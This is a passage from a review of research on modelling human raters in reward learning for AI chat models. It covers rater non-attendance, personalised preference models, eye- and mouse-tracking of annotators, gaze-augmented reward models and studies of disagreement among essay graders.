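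However, the minimums in Agnihotri and colleagues' method apply to averages. They set how often the model's responses should beat a comparison model's on each feature, so a model that usually gives the right dose could meet the minimum for accuracy and still sometimes give a dangerous one.

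## The view that raters should be modelled separately

If developers record who gave each rating, they can fit separate weights for each rater instead of one set for everyone. Suppose one rater gives length a weight of 1 and another gives it −1. Pooling their votes gives length a weight of zero, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either of them will pick a response that is one unit longer. Separate models correctly predict 73% for the first rater and 27% for the second.

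### Classes of people who ignore a feature

Economists have long studied this problem with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options such as train journeys with different fares and travel times. A latent-class model divides people into classes with different weights, using only their choices. To study non-attendance, analysts usually allow two weights for each feature, one estimated from the choices and the other set to zero. With K features there are 2ᴷ combinations, and each combination is a class. The probability of one person's choices is

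share of class 1 × P(all their choices, given class 1's weights) + share of class 2 × P(all their choices, given class 2's weights) + …

Fitting looks for the weights and shares that make everyone's choices most probable.

Suppose half the raters on a panel are attentive to accuracy and give it a weight of 2, while the other half ignore it. When one response is a unit more accurate, attentive raters pick it 88% of the time and the others 50%. If a rater picks the more accurate response in all four such comparisons, the chance that the rater is attentive rises from 50% to 91%. If the rater picks it in only two of the four, the chance falls to 15%. A single vote for the more accurate response would raise the chance from 50% to only 64%, so modelling raters separately requires several choices from each person.

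This design's weakness is that its only low weight is zero. A rater with a weight of 0.2 picks the more accurate response 55% of the time. That rate fits a weight of zero much better than a weight of 2, so the model classifies this rater as ignoring accuracy. Distinguishing 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 400 comparisons from one person.

In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) analysed data from 368 British rail and bus commuters, who each chose between three trips ten times. The standard model, which sets the weight on fare to zero for one class of people, implied that 44% of commuters ignored the fare. When the researchers estimated that class's weight instead, the model fitted much better, and the weight was small but clearly different from zero. They then tried a more flexible model that kept the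 zero class but let everyone else's weights vary continuously.

| Feature of the trip | Apparently ignored, standard model | Apparently ignored, flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| How often delays happen | 74% | 0% |
| Average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| Free text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |

In a second study, of 996 rail commuters, the share who seemed to ignore the fare fell from 39% to 16%.

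Even a very flexible model can leave it unclear whether people are ignoring a feature or have an unusual taste for it. In *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, Vij and Krueger (2017) fitted 2,048 classes to data on how people travel, with four possible weights for each kind of travel time. About 23% of travellers appeared insensitive to waiting time, while the rest valued saving an hour of it at between $5.70 and $16.30. But Vij and Krueger had assumed that nobody likes waiting. When they dropped that assumption, the same 23% appeared to value an extra hour of waiting at $2, and the result was too strong to dismiss as noise. Whether an analyst calls this non-attendance or a taste depends on whether they find it plausible that people enjoy waiting. A model of AI ratings could raise the same difficulty if some raters' weight on accuracy came out slightly below zero.

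### A hidden variable for each rater

Latent-class models need a list of features to work with. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without one. In their method, a network called the encoder reads several of a rater's comparisons and summarises them as a hidden variable z, which is a short list of numbers. Because a few comparisons leave room for doubt, the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution over possible values of z instead of a single value. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

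log P(the rater's votes, given z) − β × (distance of z's distribution from a standard bell curve)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual votes.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters who each judged only one feature, either helpfulness or honesty. It predicted 74.8% of their choices, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gap is wide partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which the two types of rater disagreed, and a single score for everyone can predict only about half of those choices. With four types of rater, who sometimes agreed, the method predicted 61.5% of choices and the ordinary model 53.5%. The method still beat the ordinary model when a quarter of the votes used to infer z were wrong. Poddar and colleagues say they used synthetic data because no large, realistic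 dataset of differing preferences existed.

The hidden variable can also carry no information about the rater. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes produces the same z for everyone. The reward model can already predict many votes from the text alone, and an uninformative z reduces the penalty to zero, so training may settle on giving each response the same score for all raters.

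To fix this, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each rater by reversing all of that rater's choices. If z contains anything about the rater's preferences, it should change when the choices are reversed. They therefore train the encoder so that the average z for the invented rater is the negative of the real rater's. The table shows how often each method predicted simulated raters' choices correctly.

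| Types of rater | Bradley-Terry | Hidden variable | Hidden variable with invented opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

The original method collapsed with four types and did no better than pooling. It didn't collapse with two types, but was only 0.1 points better than pooling. These gains are far smaller than the 25 points that Poddar and colleagues reported for two types, presumably because both types agreed on the winner in more of the pairs.

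Modelling raters separately is harder when each person gives few ratings. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) addresses data that stay divided among many users, where each user's z is unstable because it is estimated from a small sample. It starts each estimate from what other users' data suggest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) derives each person's weights from a distribution so that training can account for uncertainty. Both approaches use the available ratings more carefully, but neither can be used to infer a person's view of a feature that never varied in the responses that person compared.

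### Finding groups without rater identities

Encoders and latent classes both need data showing which ratings came from the same person, and pooled datasets don't record that. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover the groups without that information. They look for a set of scoring functions that includes one suited to each group, rather than a single function that suits everyone moderately well.

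A scoring function passes a vote if it gives the winner the higher score. It is Pareto-optimal if no other function passes all the votes it passes and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if votes contain no noise, the best function for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. This is easiest to see when every group has voted on every pair. If nurses are one of the groups, any vote that their best function fails contradicts a nurse's vote on the same pair, so no other function can pass that vote without failing the nurse's.

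To find such functions, the researchers start with many random candidates and put the votes in a random order. They keep only the candidates that pass the first vote, then only those that also pass the second, and so on, skipping any vote that no remaining candidate passes. If the nurse's vote comes first among the three on the patient's question, only candidates that rank the terse response with the right dose higher remain, and the two conflicting votes have no effect. If the copy editor's vote comes first, the candidates that rank the tidy response higher remain. Repeating this with new orders produces a varied set of functions, which the researchers alter slightly at random and select from again.

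Each function in the set scores every response, which preserves information that distributional preference learning loses. Suppose half the raters score response C at 1 and response D at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Both responses then have the same range of scores. Those ranges don't show that the raters who like C are the ones who dislike D, but two complete scoring functions do.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied the method to the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. The average score across the set was higher for the harmful response on 17.6% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Using the 10th percentile of the scores instead of the average reduced this to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% achieved by the best version of distributional preference learning. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from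 68.2% to about 66%.

Real votes contain noise, however, and the procedure treats every vote as a separate goal, so a function that agrees with a careless vote can survive if that vote comes early in the order. The set also has no labels, so developers still need some ratings from a new user to choose a function for that person.

### Where raters differ most

A simpler approach is to measure which weights vary between people. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used an automated method to find features in seven datasets of ratings. Only one of these, Community Alignment, had enough ratings from identifiable raters for them to study individuals. For each feature they fitted

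P(A over B) = σ(α + βₐΔ + γℓ), with βₐ ~ N(β, τ²)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, Δ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The constants α and γ are the same for all raters. Each rater a has a weight βₐ, and these weights follow a bell curve with average β and spread τ. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model. A large τ means raters disagree about the feature.

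Raters differed most over layout. The weight on writing in paragraphs instead of lists had a spread of 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. The average weight was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The last column below gives the same kind of estimate for three other features, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

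| Feature | Average weight | Spread | Raters who lean against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in plain prose instead of an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

Pooling the raters therefore misrepresents a sizeable minority on layout but very few people on practical suggestions. But the model's bell curve has no separate group at zero, so it can't show how many raters never noticed the layout.

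Movva and colleagues then tested whether a personal weight on layout improved predictions. They estimated the average weights from people who had given relatively few ratings. For each of the more active raters, they adjusted only the layout weight, using between one and 16 of that person's conversations, and tested the result on the rest. The gain in AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate two outcomes, grew with the number of conversations and reached 1.1% with 16. When they used only a few conversations, choosing ones in which the responses differed greatly in layout gave larger gains.

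The gain is modest because a small number of votes gives only an imprecise estimate of a rater's weight. Suppose a rater makes 16 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit on layout. An estimate of the rater's weight from those votes alone has a standard error of about 0.5, which is larger than the spread of 0.42 between raters. The best estimate therefore lies only about 41% of the way from the average weight to the estimate from this rater's votes. For a feature with a spread of 0.22, it lies only 16% of the way. Movva and colleagues say their data are too sparse to estimate personal weights for many features at once.

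### Tastes and oversights

Modelling raters separately has another problem that more ratings wouldn't solve, because a rater who overlooks errors doesn't necessarily prefer them. If two responses are equally tidy and only one has the right dose, a copy editor who never checks doses will pick the right one about half the time. A separate model of the copy editor gives accuracy a weight of zero, and no other weight would predict those choices better. Training a chat model on that score wouldn't reward it for giving the copy editor the right dose, even when the copy editor is the patient.

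The usual tests can't detect this, because they measure how well a model predicts a person's other votes. Someone who overlooks doses in one conversation will probably overlook them in the next, so a model that learns the oversight predicts their votes better. Pooling may look worse than separate modelling on these tests because it includes the nurse's knowledge in the copy editor's score.

Asking people why they ignored a feature helps to separate the two cases. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked this of people who had taken part in a choice experiment. Some had ignored a feature because it didn't affect them, and a zero weight is correct for them. But the researchers concluded that analysts shouldn't give a zero weight to every feature that people say they ignored. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant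 attributes in stated choice surveys*, describes another explanation, that complicated surveys overload people and lead them to skip information. In that case, their choices don't show how much the skipped feature matters to them.

Developers could also point out the wrong dose and ask the rater to choose again. A copy editor who switches to the other response had overlooked the error or failed to recognise it, while one who keeps the original choice is closer to expressing a taste. The test is imperfect because pointing out the error also suggests that it should matter.

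### Letting people correct their weights

People can correct a mistaken inference more easily if they can read it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that puts a person's inferred weights into plain language. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into a small set of named features, such as emotional depth or humour for films. The method then uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight they give each feature.

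In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. Some only made choices, while others also saw three statements after each choice about what the model had inferred, such as that they liked emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

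The edits enter the model as a starting estimate. If θ is the list of a person's weights and θ̄ is the list that their edits suggest, fitting minimises

−log P(the person's choices, given θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The λ term keeps all the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards the edits. A larger μ gives the edits more influence relative to the choices.

Without edits, the named features improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random directions in the data. The table shows what the edits added.

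| Type of edit | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so they partly make up for a lack of ratings. But people's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who confirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the edited summaries of their tastes, even though those summaries predicted their choices no better.

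Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test edits on ratings of AI responses. They extracted 15 named features from such responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. If accuracy were among the features, a copy editor who read "you are indifferent to accuracy" would probably object. Correcting that statement would restore accuracy's weight in the copy editor's model, but the copy editor still couldn't tell which dose was right.

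### Personalising only harmless features

To reduce the risks of personalisation, Movva and colleagues limit it to features where a mistake does little harm. Their method lets the weight on layout vary between people and keeps every other weight at the average. Someone who likes paragraphs gets paragraphs, but their political views don't change what the chatbot tells them about politics. This reduces the danger of echo chambers, in which people mostly hear opinions they already hold. It also prevents the copy editor's oversight from lowering the weight on accuracy in that editor's own model.

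This is a good reply to the objection about oversights, but it gives up part of the original aim. Movva and colleagues accept that less transparent methods, which personalise everything, may predict votes better. Developers also have to decide which features are harmless, and even layout can matter if a patient needs to find one dose among several. The experiment can't show how much raters differ in the weight they give to accuracy, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

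Keeping accuracy at its average weight also keeps the effect of pooling. In the earlier panel of three, averaging reduced the nurse's weight of 0.6 on accuracy to 0.2. Developers who know which ratings came from the nurse could use 0.6 for everyone and still let each person choose between paragraphs and lists. But they would have to decide that the nurse is right about how much accuracy matters, which the ratings alone can't establish.

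## Do raters look at different parts of a response? Eye-tracking and mouse-tracking studies

Votes alone can't show what a rater looked at. Models of non-attendance try to infer it from people's choices, but they can mistake a feature the rater gave little weight for one the rater ignored. Recording where people look while they compare responses is more direct. Studies that do this find that raters often skip parts of a response and read in different ways. None of them tests whether a nurse and a copy editor look at different parts, and eye movements alone can't show which feature a rater is judging.

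### What the recordings measure

A reader's eyes move along a line of text in jumps, stopping on one word and then another. Researchers call each stop a fixation, and readers take in new text only during fixations. An eye-tracker films the eyes, estimates where on the screen they are pointing, and matches each fixation to the nearest word. Researchers can then add up the time spent on each word and see which passages the reader returned to.

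Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye-tracker to record people reading AI responses for *OASST-ETC Dataset*. The first fixation on a word lasted 0.34 seconds on average, and readers didn't stop at all on about half the words. They could still have seen many of the words they skipped, because people who read from left to right take in three or four letters to the left of a fixation and 14 or 15 to the right, according to research cited in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In the phrase "take two tablets", for example, someone who stops on "take" can probably see the other two words without stopping again.

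Laboratory eye-trackers are expensive, and participants have to come to the lab. A cheaper method is to blur the text on an ordinary web page and sharpen only a small patch around the mouse cursor. People move the cursor along the lines to read, and the software records its path. This gives better evidence of what someone didn't read, because any passage the cursor never reached stayed blurred. But it also makes reading slower and less natural, which may encourage people to skip.

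### Raters who stop before the end

*Tracing How Annotators Think* used blurred text to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of responses taken from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The 300 people recruited online judged ten pairs each, so three people judged every pair. For each pair, they chose the more helpful response and then picked a reason from a short menu.

Raters re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. They re-read the chosen response in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% read the chosen response last, perhaps to confirm their decision. Few raters re-read in all ten of their trials or in none, so re-reading seems to depend on the pair of responses as well as the rater. It didn't depend on how similar the two responses were in meaning.

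Many raters also decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one.

Pooling votes cancels out oversights only if raters miss different things. If all three raters stop before the last line, a warning there affects nobody's vote. The skipped endings therefore fit the view that pooling favours whatever is easiest to notice.

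Agreement between raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a choice between two equally popular options, that means agreeing about five times in eight. The researchers compared how pairs of raters read when they agreed and when they didn't:

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
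| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Raters who disagreed were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which suggests these pairs were harder to judge. Re-reading in general was more common among raters who agreed.

The last row is the most relevant to divided attention. Overlap is the number of words both raters focused on, divided by the number at least one of them focused on. Suppose a response has 100 words and each rater focuses on 25. If they have seven words in common, at least one of them focused on 43 words, and the overlap is 7/43, or 0.16. With six words in common, it is 6/44, or 0.14. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing raters is therefore about one word in this example. The difference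 wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

The overlap of 0.16 makes the raters' reading look more different than it was, because it compares single words. Two raters who read the same sentence, one pausing on the odd-numbered words and the other on the even-numbered ones, would have an overlap of zero. Two raters who each focused on a random quarter of the words would have an overlap of about 0.14. Comparing whole sentences would be a fairer test, because it would count the first pair as having read the same thing.

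Even a clear difference in overlap wouldn't show that looking at different words causes disagreement. Raters tend to re-read the response they choose and stop reading the one they reject. Two raters who choose the same response will therefore re-read the same text and skip the end of the same rejected response, which raises their overlap even if they began by reading the same way.

### Laboratory and webcam studies

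In the laboratory study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 24 participants compared pairs of responses from the public dataset OASST1. They read the prompt, then each response on its own screen, and then chose between the two. Each participant could skip up to 15 of 45 prompts if they didn't feel qualified to judge them, an option many paid raters lack.

Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, these labels came from the people who originally labelled OASST1, not from the eye-tracking participants. The preferred responses were also longer, so the two sets differed in more than quality. When several participants had read the same response, the researchers averaged their measurements to smooth out individual differences, but a study of whether raters look at different parts of a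 response would need to keep those differences.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied people in a more ordinary setting. They had 59 crowd workers ask chatbots about topics of their own choice, recorded their mouse movements, and used the workers' own webcams to track their gaze. The dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks. In about half of them, the worker compared two responses side by side.

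Reading styles varied widely between sessions. In some, workers read steadily to the end, and in others they read up to a point and then went back, or barely read the response at all. The study grouped sessions rather than workers, so it doesn't show that each worker has a fixed style. On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of a response, as in PreferRead. Attention also depended on the page layout. In the response on the right, workers concentrated on the opening words, while in the one on the left they focused on the end of the first line and the start of the next few.

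Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which response a worker preferred:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and responses | 55% |
| All recorded features of mouse, gaze and text length | 60.7% |
| The 50 most useful features | 64.2% |
| The same, without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same, without the mouse | 60.9% |

The 64.2% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. The 60.7% doesn't have this problem and still beats the text alone. Removing the mouse data hurt performance more than removing the gaze data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long response.

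These predictions show that behaviour can help predict which response a person prefers, but not explain why. The most useful features mainly measured time, such as how long a worker spent on each response. Workers who read further into a response were also more likely to prefer it. None of the features records whether a worker looked at a fact, a heading or a friendly phrase.

Webcam eye-tracking can't reliably show which line of a response a rater is reading. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (Lau and Kasneci, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and put the typical error at 3 to 4.5 degrees. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from the screen, that is 3 to 5 centimetres, or several lines of ordinary text. Webcam estimates also drift towards the centre of the screen, and measured effects are usually 40–60% of their size in the laboratory. The review concludes that webcams work well for large areas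 of the screen. They can therefore show whether a rater is looking at the left or right response.

### Looking at what one is about to choose

The studies also differ on how reading time relates to preference. Laboratory participants spent longer on the words of rejected responses, while crowd workers spent more time on the responses they liked. Both findings could be right, since a confusing sentence takes longer to read and raters read a good answer to the end. In one PreferRead trial, which used a request for flavourings to mix into beef patties, the rater dwelt on an odd claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the response that contained it. The recording doesn't show whether the claim amused the rater, or bothered them but not enough to change their mind.

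Looking time is also a poor guide to what caused a choice, because people look longer at something once they have begun to choose it. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), thirty people each picked one image from each of 60 AI-generated pairs while a laboratory eye-tracker followed their gaze. They looked equally at both images until about a second before they chose, then shifted their gaze towards the one they were going to pick. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

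People chose the image they looked at last 76% of the time, but the image they looked at first did not predict their choice. When Papadopoulos and colleagues left out the last fixation, the remaining measurements still predicted 68% of choices. They take this as a sign that the preference develops throughout the trial, not only at the end.

The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because the remaining measurements still include the rest of the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a gap of 0.17 seconds. If the chosen image's share of looking time rises steadily from 50% to 80% over the last second, people look at it for up to 0.3 seconds longer than the other image in that second alone. The late shift could therefore account for the entire gap. Earlier research also suggests that the influence can run in the other direction, with looking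 at an option helping to form a preference for it.

A copy editor who spends a long time looking at the tidy response about medicine may have been persuaded by its layout, or may have already decided and be checking that decision. To tell which, researchers would have to control what people look at instead of only recording it.

Gaze may be more useful for finding uncertain votes. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence in their choice and 0.31 times when they had high confidence. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time. Similarly, PreferRead found that raters who went back and forth between responses disagreed more. But a rater who notices that the warmer response has the wrong dose also has good reason to hesitate, so hesitation alone may not justify discounting a vote.

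### When each feature has its own place

Gaze is much more informative when each feature has its own place on the screen. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 students to choose between mobile phone contracts, two at a time. The screen showed a table with six criteria, and an eye-tracker measured how long each student looked at each criterion.

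| Criterion | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|
| Monthly fee | 4.40 s |
| Data included | 3.54 s |
| Calls included | 2.37 s |
| Charge for extra data | 2.11 s |
| Charge for extra calls | 1.61 s |
| Initial deposit | 1.44 s |

These times helped predict what students would choose. A model fitted only to choices correctly predicted about 71% of the choices the researchers had held back. Adding the time spent on each criterion raised this to 78%, and also adding the total decision time raised it to 82%. The improvement depended on the statistical assumptions, and one version did hardly better than the model fitted only to choices.

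The shortest time recorded for any criterion was 0.32 seconds, so students apparently glanced at all six criteria every time. The fitted models suggest that two students decided almost entirely by the monthly fee. The eye-tracking data suggest that these two saw the other five criteria but gave them little weight. Someone modeling only their choices might have concluded that they ignored those criteria.

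Even in a table, how long people look at a criterion doesn't directly measure how much weight they give it. Jiang and colleagues found that people looked longer at a criterion when the two contracts had similar values for it. Someone who cares a lot about the fee may need only a glance to see that 29 yuan is less than 199, but may look back and forth between 119 and 129.

Chatbot responses aren't laid out like this, because the same words can matter for more than one feature. For example, a nurse may stop on the sentence "Don't worry, two tablets every hour is fine" because the dose is dangerous, and a copy editor may stop on it because it sounds reassuring. Their fixations could be identical even though the nurse is judging accuracy and the copy editor is judging tone. Other features have no specific location. A missing warning gives a safety reviewer nothing to look at, and raters can see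 that a response is long or has headings without stopping on a particular word.

Gaze data are better at ruling out a feature than at showing that a rater judged it. For example, a medicine's dose can't have affected the vote if the rater's gaze never came near the sentence that states it. But a recording of the rater reading that sentence doesn't show what they thought of the dose.

### Reward models trained on gaze

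*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which tries to improve reward models by giving them information about gaze. One model takes the prompt and response and predicts how people's eyes would move over the text, including how long people would look at each word and how many times their eyes would stop. A small network converts these predictions into the same form as the reward model's representation of the text. The reward model receives both and is trained on ordinary preference votes. The researchers report accuracy gains of more than 10% on several datasets.

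Lee and colleagues refined this by allowing for the words that readers see on either side of a fixation. Their method takes the predicted reading time for each token (a word or part of one) and shares it with the tokens around it. The share that token j gives to token i is proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets how far the time spreads. The reward model learns one value of σ for the left and another for the right. In one set of runs these averaged 0.80 and 3.47. With those values, a token four places to the right gets about half as much as the token in the middle, while one two places to the left gets only 4% as much.

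On OASST1, this raised accuracy to 74.8%, from 69.2% when the predicted time was left where it was. The comparison doesn't show how much gaze adds to text alone. Spreading the time equally in both directions did nearly as well, at 74.2%, so smoothing out noisy predictions may account for much of the benefit. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the time spread further to the left than to the right, the opposite of how people read English.

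Predicted gaze seems to help with training too. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used it in reward models and to divide the reward for a response among its words. Training took less computation, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) used real and predicted gaze to train models to recognise grammatical sentences, and also reported gains.

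None of this recovers the hidden context in pooled ratings. GazeReward predicts eye movements from the text, so its prediction for a given response is the same whether a nurse or a copy editor rated it. These predictions may help a reward model learn which words readers usually dwell on, but they can't show that one rater skipped the dose. If most people skim the ends of responses, a model that imitates their reading could learn to give less weight to a warning in the last line.

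Recorded gaze can differ between raters, but it is harder to use. Chang and colleagues built a reward model from mouse and gaze data, so it can score a response only after somebody has read it. They used its predictions to train eight small chat models and had an AI judge score the results out of ten. Training on text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35, while including gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. The researchers suspect that their model had learned from noise in the webcam data.

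### An experiment that could settle the question

The studies of AI responses weren't designed to compare raters from different backgrounds. The PreferRead team recorded age, race and gender but doesn't report whether reading differed between these groups. Everyone in the laboratory study of OASST1 had at least a master's degree. Chang and colleagues added the worker's identity to their prediction model for the five most active crowd workers. This didn't improve its predictions, but the five may have had similar training.

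A better test would have nurses, copy editors and safety reviewers judge the same medical responses, with the text blurred except around the cursor. Each response would have several versions that differed in only one feature, such as whether the dose was right, or whether a friendly phrase or a warning was included. Each rater would see only one version. Cursor movements would show whether a rater had read the dose, and comparing votes across versions would show whether the dose had affected the group's choices. After voting, raters would look at the sentence giving the dose and say whether it was correct.

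Together, these measurements would separate the explanations that a vote or a recording alone leaves mixed up:

| Did raters read the dose? | Did a wrong dose change their votes? | Could they spot the error when asked? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | They didn't attend to it |
| Yes | No | No | They couldn't judge it |
| Yes | No | Yes | They gave it little weight |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | They judged it and it mattered |

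To deal with reverse causation, a study would have to control some of what raters see. In a random half of the comparisons, the software could block the vote until the rater had uncovered the sentence with the dose. If copy editors then chose the response with the right dose more often, non-attendance had affected their earlier votes. Requiring raters to uncover a sentence also hints that it matters, so in other comparisons the software should require them to uncover a harmless sentence instead.

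If a wrong dose reduces the share of copy editors who choose a response from 60% to 50%, the experiment would need nearly 400 votes on each version to detect the drop reliably, and more if the same people vote many times. Differences in reading should be easier to detect. If 90% of nurses and 60% of copy editors read the dose, about 30 people in each group would be enough.

The researchers should also test whether raters from the same profession look at the same parts of a response more than raters from different professions do, counting shared sentences instead of shared words. If two nurses overlap no more than a nurse and a copy editor do, profession has little effect on where people look, and a panel drawn from more professions wouldn't fix non-attendance.

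## Do raters with different backgrounds give different reasons?

Researchers can study what raters made of a text by asking for their reasons, or by having people from several professions judge the same texts and seeing who agrees with whom. The classic example comes from the grading of student essays.

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They chose from nine grades, and the researchers deliberately set no common standard. About 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

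More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought". They used factor analysis, which groups readers whose grades rise and fall together, to identify the schools. Diederich later described each school as giving most weight to a different quality: ideas, grammar and spelling, organisation, wording, or personal style.

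These schools did not simply follow professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so knowing that a reader was a lawyer did little to predict which other readers they would agree with. The English teachers may have drawn more agreement because they graded more consistently. Suppose lawyers and English teachers value the same things but differ in skill, so that a lawyer's grades correlate with underlying merit at 0.5 and an English teacher's at 0.6. Two lawyers' grades would then correlate at 0.25, and a lawyer's and an English teacher's at 0.30.

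The study also shows that average grades can be stable even when individual readers agree only weakly. If two readers' grades typically correlate at 0.31, the average grade from 53 readers should correlate at about 0.96 with the average from another 53 similar readers. But a panel with more readers from one school could produce equally stable grades that favoured different papers.

Torgerson and Green (1950) had found tentative signs of the same pattern in a smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*. They compared 20 readers of 38 essays and found considerable general agreement. They also found three weakly defined groups of readers, but thought these might be due to chance.

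### How experts and crowd workers explain their choices

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of the reasons experts and crowd workers give when judging AI responses. The researchers hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. For each question, taken from Reddit, an expert compared two answers, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers then analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from crowd workers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web.

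The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations, and the crowd workers mentioned it in 20. The experts gave completeness as the deciding factor in 12 explanations, and the crowd workers did so in six. Crowd workers were more likely than experts to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand, and they were equally likely to do so.

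The gap on accuracy is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the gap on completeness could easily be. The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups judged different questions and AI systems, and the crowd workers' explanations were optional. The experts also wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any feature but doesn't explain why the crowd workers cited conciseness more often.

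Much of this difference seems to come from skill. The crowd workers generally judged accuracy by checking whether web pages supported a statement, and these checks covered only part of each answer. Completeness is even harder to judge, because a rater has to know what is missing. One expert preferred an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes of baldness to one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both answers left out genetics. A crowd worker might care just as much about completeness but have no way of noticing the omission.

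Experts in the same field also often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing the same features differently.

### Reasons before and after seeing a response

Reasons also depend on when researchers ask for them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant read three prompts in one subject, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three AI responses to each prompt and revised their criteria or added new ones. The table gives the average number of criteria of several kinds.

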